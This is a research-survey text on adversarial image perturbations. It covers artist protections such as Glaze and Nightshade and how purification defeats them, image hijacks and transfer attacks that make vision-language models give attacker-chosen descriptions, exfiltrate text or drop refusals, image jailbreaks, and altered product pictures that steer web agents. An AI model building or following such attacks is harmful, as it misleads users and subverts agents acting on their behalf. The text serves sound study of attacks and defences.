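Text-to-image models learn from pictures paired with captions. A Nightshade picture might look like a dog to a person and have a caption about a dog, while the features a model extracts from it resemble those of a cat. If enough such pictures enter the training data, the model draws cats when users ask for dogs. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a misalignment between a concept and its text, aimed at particular prompts. It affects everyone who uses the word in a prompt, including people who have never copied an artist.

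Nightshade relies on many artists altering their pictures, because one altered picture does little. Altering a picture this way also does not stop anyone from editing it. The deterrent depends on developers not knowing which pictures are poisoned. If they can recognise poisoned pictures and discard them, the model is safe, though the artist's work is still kept out of it. If they can also clean the pictures, they can train on her work after all.

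### Tests against a determined imitator

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against purification, which means processing a picture to remove a perturbation before giving it to a model. To find out what a moderately resourceful forger could achieve, they mostly combined existing image tools that need little expertise. They compared four countermeasures to these protections with plain fine-tuning, in which the forger does not try to get around the protection.

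The study covered five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated images for 10 prompts. Five online workers then compared each image with one from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected work. One set of comparisons asked which image looked better and another asked which captured the style better. The success rate is the share of judgements that favoured the image made from protected art:

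success rate = (judgements favouring the forger's image) / (10 prompts × 5 judges).

The rate would be about 50 per cent if the protection made no difference and near zero if it always spoiled the imitation.

Glaze did worse than expected even before the forger tried to defeat it. With plain fine-tuning, judges preferred the image made from protected art about 30 per cent of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculated that the original Glaze results implied a rate of at most 10 per cent. They reasoned that a judge should prefer the image from protected art only if that imitation succeeded, which happened in 6 per cent of cases in the Glaze study, or if the imitation from unprotected art failed, which happened in 4 per cent. They traced the gap to small differences between their fine-tuning software and the Glaze team's. They used a standard public script that wasn't written with Glaze in mind,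 and an artist cannot control which script a forger picks.

The most effective single countermeasure had a median success rate above 40 per cent against each of the three tools. It worked about equally well on historical painters (42.2 per cent) and on contemporary artists whose work was probably rare in the model's training data (43.5 per cent). That comparison matters because the Glaze team had criticised IMPRESS, an earlier purification method, for working poorly on artists who were not in the training data. They had also criticised its evaluation for using automated scores instead of human judges. Hönig and colleagues used human judges.

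A rate of 40 per cent is still short of 50, so some protection remained. The claim that forgeries became indistinguishable from those made with unprotected art rests more on another test, in which the researchers kept the countermeasure whose image human judges rated best for each prompt. This erased the remaining disadvantage, but it compared the best of four attempts with a single attempt on unprotected art. A real forger can also make four attempts, so the test fairly shows what a forger can achieve, but it measures the perturbation's remaining effect less exactly.

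Protection also varied greatly between artists. It worked best for those whose style the model imitated badly even from unprotected pictures, so the perturbation may have done little to protect them. Artists have no way to check whether they are in this group.

Hönig and colleagues also differed from the Glaze study in using online workers as judges. They would have preferred artists, but most of those they approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' limitations. An online worker may miss a difference in brushwork that a painter would notice. But customers are seldom painters, and an imitation that satisfies them can cost the artist a commission. Neither panel can represent both artists and customers, but the forger's success with lay judges is enough to undermine a claim of reliable protection.

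### Detecting and removing the perturbation

Anyone can download a public protection tool and use it to produce as many altered pictures as they like. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) learns from such examples what the tool's perturbations have in common, uses these regularities to recognise altered pictures, and then removes the perturbation.

LightShed recognised 99.98 per cent of the Nightshade pictures in the tests and raised no false alarms on clean ones. Poisoning needs many pictures to get through, so it would have almost no effect on a developer who used a detector this accurate. Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed can clean the pictures and that a single model can recognise the output of several other tools. They tested it on Glaze as well. In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Foerster said that artists who use such tools still risk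 having their work used for training without their consent. The researchers share the code only on request and only for research.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image-to-image models can defeat a range of protections, so purification no longer requires a purpose-built program. The researchers expect the threat to grow as these models improve. Such models are useful because they can produce a clean, plausible picture from an imperfect one, and the same ability helps them remove perturbations. A developer can also leave the pictures unchanged and make the diffusion model itself more resistant, as Lee and colleagues did when they retrained Stable Diffusion's encoder to resist perturbations.

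### The disadvantage of committing first

An artist cannot change a perturbation after posting the picture, so a copier can keep the file until someone finds a way to defeat the perturbation. Hönig and colleagues think the copier's advantage of acting second matters more than the faults of any particular tool. Updating the tool protects only new uploads. Even if the artist replaces an old picture with a better-protected version, the earlier file may survive in an internet archive or on the copier's disk.

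Time therefore works against her. Suppose that each year brings a one-in-five chance of a tool that defeats today's perturbation. The chance that the perturbation still works after ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The real odds are unknown, and in this case the copier did not even have to wait, because the most successful methods in Hönig and colleagues' study relied on techniques older than the protections themselves. (The operator of a CAPTCHA is in a better position, since it can issue new perturbations with new puzzles.)

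Salman and colleagues saw the difficulty from the start and proposed that developers of image generators offer a service that perturbs users' pictures, then train each new model to fail on those same perturbations. In effect, developers would build a backdoor into their own products. The perturber and the model's developer, normally opponents, would cooperate, so protection could last from one model to the next. But it would cover only the models of developers who took part, and a forger could use someone else's. Salman and colleagues therefore suggest that policymakers might have to encourage or compel developers to join.

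### Whether a higher cost is worth having

Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze 2.0 was no better than the original version against their methods. The Glaze team responded to the study with version 2.1, which protects against the specific countermeasures it used. Hönig and colleagues acknowledge the change, but reply that it does not help pictures already online and that someone can adapt to the new version too.

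Part of the dispute is over how much protection the tools are meant to give. Shan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they did not believe Glaze would be future-proof and had repeatedly told users so. They presented it as some protection for artists while slower legal and regulatory efforts took hold. On this view, Glaze is still useful even if a forger can defeat it, because many casual imitators may not bother, and each extra step takes time and may reduce the quality of the result.

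Even modest protection could be valuable if it lets artists keep advertising their work online, because they might otherwise post less. In the Glaze survey, more than 95 per cent of artists posted their work online, and 53 per cent of those expected to remove some of it or post less. More than half of that group thought doing so would significantly harm their careers.

Hönig and colleagues reply that the extra effort is too small to rely on, since a forger with little skill can use the methods they tested. They also warn that an artist who believes her pictures are safe may publish work she would otherwise have withheld, and end up worse off than with no protection at all. The alterations also lower the quality of the published picture.

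Both arguments depend on behaviour that none of these experiments measured. The experiments show what an imitator can do after deciding to try, but not how many give up when the first attempt fails, or how many artists post more because they trust the tool. Glaze had been downloaded more than 740,000 times by June 2023, which is evidence that artists want protection, not of how the tool affects imitators. The evidence is strong enough to reject these perturbations as a dependable barrier, but how much they deter people who would make only a casual attempt is still unknown.

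Zhang and colleagues think researchers should stop promising absolute prevention and measure how much harder a protection makes unauthorised use. For protections against training, they suggest counting the additional data, computing power, adaptation or queries that an unauthorised user needs to get a usable model. This would distinguish a tool that adds a minute of work from one that adds a month, even though both can eventually be defeated.

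### The evidence in 2026

In their August 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues distinguish protections against training from "generative safeguards," which are meant to stop an already trained model from editing a picture or reproducing the person in it. AdvDM, Glaze and Nightshade belong to the first group and PhotoGuard to the second. Zhang and colleagues list 34 generative safeguards and rate each by the access its makers assumed, the countermeasures they tried, and the test setting.

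PhotoGuard gets the lowest rating on all three criteria. Its successors have been tested more, and 18 of the 34 have been tested against a countermeasure aimed at the protection. Zhang and colleagues warn that this rating shows only that a test took place; the protection may have weakened under it. Only eight have black-box evidence.

Just three of the 34 have external evidence beyond studies with human participants:

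- DORMANT, which is intended to stop people from animating someone's photograph, was the subject of tests on six commercial animation services.
- IDProtector, which hinders generators from reproducing a person's identity from a reference picture, also underwent tests on commercial services.
- AIR, a protection against face swapping, has weaker evidence of this kind, because its researchers used a commercial recognition service only to score the swapped faces and did not test a commercial face-swapping product.

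DORMANT is the only one of the three whose makers also tested it against attempts to defeat its protection. None of the 34 has a record of sustained use outside experiments, so there is no evidence of how long any would keep working as commercial services change their models.

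## Altered images that mislead vision-language models

An attacker can alter a picture to change what a vision-language model tells a user about it. The attacker can do this by moving the picture's representation inside the model towards that of a different scene, much as PhotoGuard moves a photograph's latent code towards that of a grey square. The victim is usually the user, who sees an ordinary picture and has no reason to doubt the answer.

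### From a chosen answer back to the pixels

The model has an image encoder E and a connector C, which converts the encoder's output into the same kind of vectors (lists of numbers) that the language model uses to represent words. The language model receives the vectors for a picture x and the user's question q as a single sequence. To choose each word of its answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next word.

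Nobody can change a word by a small amount, because there is nothing between "cat" and "dog". Pixels can change by small amounts, however, and each stage between the pixels and the word probabilities has a gradient. If the attacker wants the answer w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(wᵢ | C(E(x + δ)), q, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁),

which falls as the chosen words become more probable. The gradient passes back through the language model, the connector and the encoder to the pixels, and PGD uses it to build the perturbation δ.

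To make a model produce a specific sentence, an altered image must make every word in it highly probable. If the sentence has 12 words and the image gives each a probability of 0.9, a model that samples words according to their probabilities will produce the full sentence only 0.9¹² ≈ 28 per cent of the time. With 0.99 per word, the figure is 89 per cent.

This calculation needs the weights of the whole model. An attacker without them can work on an image encoder alone and look for the δ that maximises

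cos(E(x + δ), E(xₜ)),

where xₜ is a picture of what the model should describe. The cosine similarity, cos, equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. The attacker gives up control of the wording, but can use any encoder that responds to pictures much as the target's encoder does. The usual choice is CLIP, a publicly available pair of encoders trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, or "embeddings".

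### Fixing the exact words

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, attacked LLaVA, an open model that joins a CLIP image encoder to the language model Llama 2. Because they had its weights, they could compute gradients from the model's answer back to the image's pixels. They call an image that controls what the model writes an "image hijack."

Bailey and colleagues computed each picture over a large collection of user instructions, so that it would work whatever the user asked. In one test, the model had to direct the user to a website of the attacker's choice. The researchers tried 1,000 instructions not used in the calculation, and counted a success only when the output matched the chosen sentence exactly. Some pictures succeeded every time, but none that the researchers found worked under the tightest limit they tried on changes to the image. Another kind of attack made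 the model copy the user's private text into a command to send an email. An altered image can also weaken a model's refusals. All the types of attack they tried succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.

For a disinformation attack, Bailey and colleagues wanted LLaVA to answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. Most questions have nothing to do with the tower, so the false claim would leave most answers unchanged, and the answers alone would provide little information for finding a picture that had the same effect. The researchers therefore recorded the probabilities that LLaVA assigned to possible words when it received the false claim as text, then searched for a picture that produced the same probabilities without the text.

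### False descriptions of open models

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, assumed that the attacker could not inspect the target model's internals. They picked a false description for each picture and used public encoders to compute perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

They compared two ways of doing this. The first brings the altered picture's embedding close to that of the sentence. The second has Stable Diffusion draw the sentence, then brings the altered picture's embedding close to that of the drawing. On one CLIP surrogate, the first method's pictures had a similarity of 0.570 to the sentence, compared with 0.302 for the second method's and 0.313 for Stable Diffusion's own drawings. The first method's pictures scored higher than actual drawings of the sentence, which suggests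 that the method was exploiting peculiarities of the surrogate. On other models, it did worse than the second method.

The table gives the similarity between each model's answer and the false description, averaged over five text encoders.

| Model | Unaltered picture | Sentence matched | Drawing matched | Drawing matched, then adjusted by queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
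| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

The unaltered pictures were unrelated to the false descriptions but still scored about 0.4, so 0.4 is the baseline. Transfer alone shifted BLIP's answers considerably, though Zhao and colleagues also used BLIP as a surrogate. It barely shifted LLaVA's or Img2Prompt's answers. The scores measure closeness of meaning and do not show how many users would have received the false description, although the researchers describe the success rate as surprisingly high.

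For the last column, the attacker submits many slightly different versions of the picture and checks which bring the answer closer to the target. The attacker uses the differences to estimate the gradient without access to the weights. This method takes hundreds of queries per picture, and it raised the score for every model.

Zhao and colleagues note that transfer depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and the target are. (The same dependence affects CAPTCHAs, where perturbations tuned to a small detector leave vision-language models mostly unaffected.)

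### Commercial models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* that Zhao and colleagues' picture matching succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. When they examined the failures of several earlier methods, they found that the perturbations looked like evenly spread noise. The models often called the pictures "blurry" or "abstract", so the perturbations had disrupted the description without replacing it with anything definite.

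Their own method, M-Attack, enlarges a different random crop of the picture at each step and moves the crop's embedding towards the target's, averaging over three surrogate CLIP encoders. The perturbation has to work in many overlapping crops, which favours recognisable details of the target scene, whereas a perturbation computed on the whole picture can match the target on the surrogates with one overall pattern. Matching whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial models. Using one encoder instead of three cut success by about 40 per cent.

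In a test on 100 pictures, M-Attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 of its full range, twice the limit Zhao and colleagues used. It succeeded 95 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94 per cent on o1, 78 per cent on Gemini 2.0 and 29 per cent on Claude 3.5. With a limit of 8/255, the rates fell to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, 46 per cent for Gemini and 5 per cent for Claude. At 4/255, they were 26, 11 and 1 per cent.

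The definition of success matters even more. Li and colleagues had each commercial model describe both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. In the rating instructions, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that the descriptions share a general theme but are not highly similar. A larger test, with 1,000 pictures, used stricter thresholds.

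| Similarity required | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

A second measure gave similar results. The researchers assigned each target picture a few keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's descriptions of the altered pictures contained at least a quarter of the keywords 82 per cent of the time, at least half of them 54 per cent of the time, and all of them 13 per cent of the time. The attack is therefore good at replacing the subject in the model's description but poor at controlling the details. Replacing the subject is enough for many purposes, such as fooling a service that uses the model to check what a picture shows.

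Models that reason at length before answering did no better. Li and colleagues suggest that these models reason only in text, after the same image-processing parts have misrepresented the picture.

Researchers have since rerun M-Attack on newer models, usually to show that their own method beats it. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results at the strict 0.9 threshold. M-Attack succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4, 1.1 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash and 3.0 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's new method succeeded 3.8, 4.0 and 12.1 per cent of the time. Claude had been the hardest of the three families to mislead in 2025, but it was the easiest in these tests. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports high success rates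 on Claude for another new method, 69.2 per cent on version 4.6 and 76.5 per cent on version 4.7. The companies do not disclose the architecture of these models, so outsiders cannot determine what caused the reversal.

The most recent results come from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. Its method had an average success rate of 66.7 per cent, compared with 45.2 per cent for the strongest earlier method, and an average similarity of 0.54. On one version of GPT-5.6, the best earlier method succeeded 25.0 per cent of the time and the new one 55.7 per cent. A low success rate for an old attack is therefore weak evidence that a new model is robust.

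Two other papers extend this work. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier methods transfer poorly because they use only the surrogate's final layer, which ties the perturbation too closely to that model. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) looks for a "universal" perturbation that works on many pictures, so the attacker need not compute a new one for each. All these figures come from the inventors of the attacks, who have an interest in reporting high numbers, but several groups have now misled commercial models by transfer.

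### Why attacks on refusals did not transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, reached an apparently opposite result. They tested more than 40 open models with images computed to weaken refusals. The images always worked on the models used to compute them and almost never on any others. This held even when those models shared an image encoder or a language model with the target, and when one image was computed on eight models at once.

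Images computed on one model worked on another only when the two were near-copies. When two models started from identical parts and differed only in some extra training data, the score for unsafe answers on the second model rose from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the first. Images computed on eight models closely related to a target worked on it almost as well as possible. But an image computed on a single model became nearly useless after that model was trained further.

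Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that attackers have too many possible pictures to choose from. A colour picture 512 pixels square has about 10^1,900,000 possible versions, while the short strings of text that do transfer between language models have roughly 10^100. A search can therefore find a picture that works against eight models without finding anything they share with a ninth. The researchers stress that they do not claim transferable attacks are impossible.

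*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation. One network might turn an input x into internal features φ(x) and compute its output as w · φ(x). A second network could rotate those features and adjust its weights to compensate, so that it computes exactly the same outputs. Any change to x then changes both outputs in the same way, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly.

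Now suppose that the attacker adds a change δ to the features instead. The first network's output moves by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. If w and δ both point east and Q is a quarter turn, the change has its full effect on the first network and none on the second. For a random rotation of H features, the best attack on the first network has an average effect on the second of about

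√(2 / πH)

times its original size, and is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. With 4,096 features, the ratio is about 1.2 per cent.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the natural input for a vision-language model's language component, while an image's vectors act more like a change to that component's internal features, which each model arranges differently. In their experiments, altered text often transferred between vision-language models, but altered images transferred only when the models' internal features were closely aligned.

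This helps to explain why M-Attack can transfer when attacks on refusals do not. M-Attack changes what the picture appears to contain. Encoders trained on large collections of pictures all learn to detect the same contents, such as dogs, cars and cakes, even if they represent them differently. Once an encoder has detected a car, the rest of the model treats it like a car in a real photograph. The attacker therefore needs the surrogate and the target to detect the same contents, but their internal features do not have to match. An image that weakens refusals has to steer the language model in a way that no ordinary picture does, and that depends on the details of one model.

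Consistent with this account, Schaeffer and colleagues mention that Bailey and colleagues had also computed hijacks on two models together, without aiming at refusals, and failed to show that the hijacks worked on other models. The difficulty seems to come from controlling the output, whether or not it is harmful. The two kinds of experiment also set different standards. M-Attack needs a loosely similar description of a single picture, whereas each of Schaeffer and colleagues' images had to work for many different requests. Neither study ran both attacks on the same models, which would be a more direct test.

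### Agents that act on an altered picture

An agent is an AI system that operates a browser or computer step by step to complete a task. A false description can do more damage when it misleads an agent, because the agent may act on it before anyone reads it. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) studied this with VisualWebArena, a test environment that includes a classifieds site, a forum and a shop.

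The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who can alter only the picture of their own product. The perturbation budget was 16/256, and the picture took up less than 5 per cent of the page. The researchers wrote 200 tasks, each with a specific goal for the attacker, such as making the agent report the wrong colour for a product or put the seller's item in the shopping cart.

Many agents use a captioner, a smaller model that describes each picture for the main model. If the captioner is public, the attacker can compute the perturbation on it directly. This attack made an agent built on GPT-4V pursue the attacker's goal in 67 per cent of tasks, and one built on GPT-4o in 31 per cent. With GPT-4o, 92 per cent of the captions contained the attacker's message, so the main model followed only about a third of those captions.

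Without a public captioner, the attacker has to rely on transfer from CLIP. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38 per cent carried the false content and the attack succeeded in 19 per cent of tasks. Without captions, the altered picture reached GPT-4o only as a small part of a screenshot, and the attack's success rate fell to 10 per cent. In a simplified test, the attack worked better when the picture filled more of the screen and no nearby text described the original. Wu and colleagues therefore expect some settings, such as mobile apps, to be more vulnerable.

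The researchers chose tasks that an agent had already completed without an attack. They started each agent on the page that contained the altered picture, so these rates do not measure how often a shopper's agent would come across such a picture.

Adding a second model to check the agent's work reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 31 to 25 per cent, but only when the attacker could not reach the checker. When the checker received captions from the same compromised captioner, the rate rose to 36 per cent, because it approved some of the attacker's actions and rejected some correct ones. Attacking the checker alone still succeeded in 8 per cent of tasks.

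Telling GPT-4o to trust the pictures when they conflicted with the text did not help, and having it reword untrusted text reduced the rate only to 27.5 per cent. The best defence was to have GPT-4o describe each picture separately and replace any caption that did not match its description. This cut the captioner attack's success to almost nothing, but an adaptive attacker could target GPT-4o's own descriptions by transfer. In the earlier test, 38 per cent of those descriptions had carried false content, so Wu and colleagues give that figure as an upper limit on the success of such an attack. The check also takes a lot of computation, since 70 per cent of the pages had more than 10 pictures.

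### Making the encoder harder to mislead

A defence in the image encoder could stop a false description before it reaches the language model. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) applies adversarial fine-tuning to vision-language models, much as Lee and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion's encoder on perturbed pictures. If an encoder gives a perturbed picture nearly the same embedding as the clean one, the attacker has much less influence over what the language model receives, whether the goal is an exact sentence or a false description.

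Defences for ordinary image classifiers have improved slowly, which gives little reason to expect a quick solution. Bailey and colleagues point out that the best accuracy on a standard set of small photographs, under perturbations of up to 8/255, rose only from 65.88 per cent in October 2020 to 70.69 per cent in August 2023. Perturbations in the commercial tests were often twice the 8/255 limit.

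A service can also process each picture before the encoder receives it. Simple cropping or resizing will probably do little against M-Attack, which builds its perturbations to survive both. Purification is more promising because the service acts after the attacker has altered the picture, the same advantage that copiers had over Glaze. But the attacker can tell from the service's answers whether the picture still works, and can upload a new one if it doesn't.

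## Distorted-text CAPTCHAs and how they were broken

Early CAPTCHA designers also altered pictures so that machines would misread them, but they used visible distortion instead of perturbations computed against a model. They bent printed words, drew lines through them and set them on busy backgrounds, which left the words readable to people but not to the text-recognition software of the time.

In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues tried to give such tests a theoretical basis. They accepted that nobody can prove that no program will ever pass a test that people pass, because the human brain can be seen as a program that passes it. They therefore borrowed a method from cryptographers, who assume that nobody can quickly factor very large numbers, then prove that anyone who broke a particular cipher could factor them quickly. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced factoring with an unsolved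 problem in artificial intelligence, so that a program that passed the test could be used to solve that problem.

### The 2003 definition

The definition describes a CAPTCHA by three numbers, α, β and η.

At least a share α of people must each pass with a probability greater than β. Only experiments can show whether they do, and the result depends on who takes part, since colour-blind people may do badly on a test that relies on colour.

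Any program that passes the test with a probability greater than a threshold η must be convertible into a solution to a hard AI problem. This conversion is called a reduction. An AI problem here is a set of questions, a rule for drawing them at random and a correct answer to each. It is hard if no current program answers correctly with a probability of at least δ within a time limit τ, and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to find. Hardness therefore depends on expert opinion at a particular time and is not a mathematical property.

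For a CAPTCHA with α = 0.9, β = 0.8 and η = 0.01, at least nine in ten people would pass more than 80 per cent of the time, and any program that passed more than 1 per cent of the time could be used to solve the hard problem.

For some tests the reduction is immediate. If a site shows a distorted picture of a word and asks for the word, a program that passes has solved the problem of reading words distorted in that way. Von Ahn and colleagues also describe a less direct test, MATCHA, which shows two pictures and asks whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. Suppose that someone has a solver for MATCHA and wants to identify a distorted picture from a collection of N originals. They can compare it with every original, keep those that the solver calls a match, and pick one at random. If the solver passes MATCHA with probability η, this finds the right original with a probability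 of at least

η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

With 1,000 originals, the guarantee is about 33 per cent for a solver that passes 99.9 per cent of the time, but only 0.45 per cent for one that passes 90 per cent of the time, because that solver may wrongly accept many of the other 999 pictures. A program can therefore do well on the test and still solve the underlying problem poorly.

The definition also requires the site to publish how the test works and hide only the random choices behind each puzzle. A test based on a secret book would not qualify, because anyone who obtained the book could pass without improving on existing AI.

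### The win-win argument

Von Ahn and colleagues claimed that a CAPTCHA built this way would be worth having even if someone broke it. Their argument has three premises:

1. Any program that passes the test can be turned into a solution to the underlying problem.
2. The problem is one that AI researchers have not been able to solve.
3. A solution would be useful for something other than passing CAPTCHAs.

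Therefore, either no program passes and the site can tell people from machines, or a program passes and AI research has gained something useful. Von Ahn and colleagues also hoped that CAPTCHAs would encourage progress, since researchers had eventually solved most AI problems that were precisely stated and publicised, such as chess.

They did not expect any one test to last, noting that many AI researchers believed every hard problem would eventually be solved. But a visitor answers a CAPTCHA within moments, so it only has to resist the programs that exist at that time. Once a program can solve it, the site can switch to a new problem. An encrypted message, by contrast, may have to stay secret for years.

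The argument leaves out a third outcome, in which a spammer pays people to solve the puzzles. The spammer then gets into the site, and AI research gains nothing. Von Ahn and colleagues' definition is about programs, so paid solvers do not contradict it, but they do mean that a test meeting the definition protects a site less. AI research also benefits only if whoever breaks the test publishes the method, which a spammer has no reason to do.

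### Gimpy

Yahoo used a CAPTCHA called EZ-Gimpy, which showed one distorted word on a cluttered background. The harder Gimpy showed ten words in overlapping pairs, and the visitor had to name any three. Mori and Malik (2003), in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, attacked both with a method for recognising shapes. Their program picks points along the edges in a picture and records where the other edge points lie around each one, with finer detail for those nearby. Two copies of a letter give similar records even if one is warped.

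On EZ-Gimpy, a version of the attack that found letters and then assembled them into words solved 158 of 191 puzzles (83 per cent), while a version that matched whole words solved 176 (92 per cent). On Gimpy, where overlapping words made single letters almost unreadable, the whole-word version named three correct words in 8 of 24 puzzles (33 per cent). A year later, Moy and colleagues, in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, reported 99 per cent on EZ-Gimpy and 78 per cent on Gimpy-r, which showed four letters.

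Mori and Malik's result is good evidence for the win-win argument. They explain on their web page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, that the same basic ideas had been used to find people in pictures, match handwritten digits and recognise three-dimensional objects. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed the work as progress, although nobody had proved that a program able to pass EZ-Gimpy could read text distorted in other ways. EZ-Gimpy's small vocabulary also helped the program, which could discard any string of letters that was not one of the 561 words.

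### Finding the letters and reading them

In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard (2004) attacked six CAPTCHAs, also called human interaction proofs, without using a dictionary. They split the task into segmentation (finding where each character is) and recognition (deciding what it is). They wrote a short image-processing routine for each site to do the segmentation, and trained a neural network on labelled characters to do the recognition.

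If segmentation succeeds with probability s, and the network reads each of n characters correctly with probability p, the chance of solving the puzzle is about

s × pⁿ.

A network that reads 95 per cent of characters correctly will solve a six-character puzzle about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶), provided that the characters have already been located. If segmentation, the step that locates them, works only one time in ten, the overall rate falls to about 7 per cent.

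| CAPTCHA | Segmentation | Recognition, per character | Average length | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

The characters in Google's puzzles often touched, which made them hard to separate. Perfect recognition would have raised the success rate only from 4.9 to 10.2 per cent. Perfect segmentation would have raised it to 0.893^6.5, or about 48 per cent.

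Segmentation is difficult partly because a recogniser finds "characters" in stray lines and in pieces of neighbouring letters. If it finds 20 candidates and only eight are real, there are 125,970 ways to choose eight. Training examples can teach it what an "A" looks like, but they can cover only a tiny part of everything that is not a character. Chellapilla and Simard used this weakness to design a harder CAPTCHA, with arcs that a program could mistake for parts of letters, and Microsoft used a similar version for Hotmail registrations.

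By 2005, computers could recognise single distorted characters at least as well as people. In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) tested 44 employees of a large software company and a neural network on the same kinds of isolated characters. They ran seven experiments, varying the amount of warping and the number of lines and arcs. The network did at least as well as the people in every experiment, and its advantage was greatest when the distortion was strong. It still recognised more than 96 per cent of characters under the strongest small-scale warping, which makes the strokes of a letter ripple, while people began to do badly at a lower setting.

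The network had one advantage in the comparison, because it had trained on 90,000 characters with the same kind of distortion and in the same font. This advantage is realistic, since an attacker can also train on puzzles from the target site. Chellapilla and colleagues concluded that designers could no longer count on recognition for much security and had to rely on segmentation.

### Why 1 per cent counts as broken

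A program that solves only one CAPTCHA in a hundred can still defeat the test, because it can keep trying, whereas a person who fails several times may give up and leave the site. The same Microsoft group wrote in *Designing Human Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPS)* (2005) that a CAPTCHA must make attacks unprofitable, so what matters is how much each success costs the attacker.

Chellapilla and Simard wanted people to pass more than 80 per cent of the time and programs less than once in 10,000 attempts (0.01 per cent). They based the second figure on the cost of an automated attempt divided by the cost of paying a person to do the work. If an automated attempt costs a ten-thousandth as much, a program that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts costs the same per success as a person. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the program is 100 times cheaper.

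Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, considered a 0.01 per cent limit on automated solvers' success rate too ambitious because a random guess can do better. For example, EZ-Gimpy used 561 words, so a guess is right about 0.18 per cent of the time. The paper proposed calling a scheme broken when a solver succeeds at least 1 per cent of the time, measured on at least 1,000 puzzles it has not seen, so that a single easy puzzle cannot determine the result.

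Websites usually limit the number of attempts from one internet address, but this may not be enough. If a site allows five attempts, a solver with a 1 per cent success rate passes at least once from about 4.9 per cent of addresses, so someone who controls 1,000 addresses can expect to open about 49 accounts. A solver can also skip puzzles for which its confidence is low, so Bursztein and colleagues recorded both the share of puzzles their solver attempted and its precision, the share of its answers that were right.

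### Design flaws in popular CAPTCHAs

Bursztein and colleagues built a solver called Decaptcha and tested it on CAPTCHAs from 15 popular websites and services. They counted a scheme as broken if Decaptcha reached a precision of at least 1 per cent. It broke 13 of them, with precision ranging from 2 per cent on Skyrock to 93 per cent on Megaupload. It solved none of the puzzles from Google or reCAPTCHA, a CAPTCHA service that other websites could use. No scheme scored between zero and 2 per cent, so a slightly higher or lower threshold would have given the same results.

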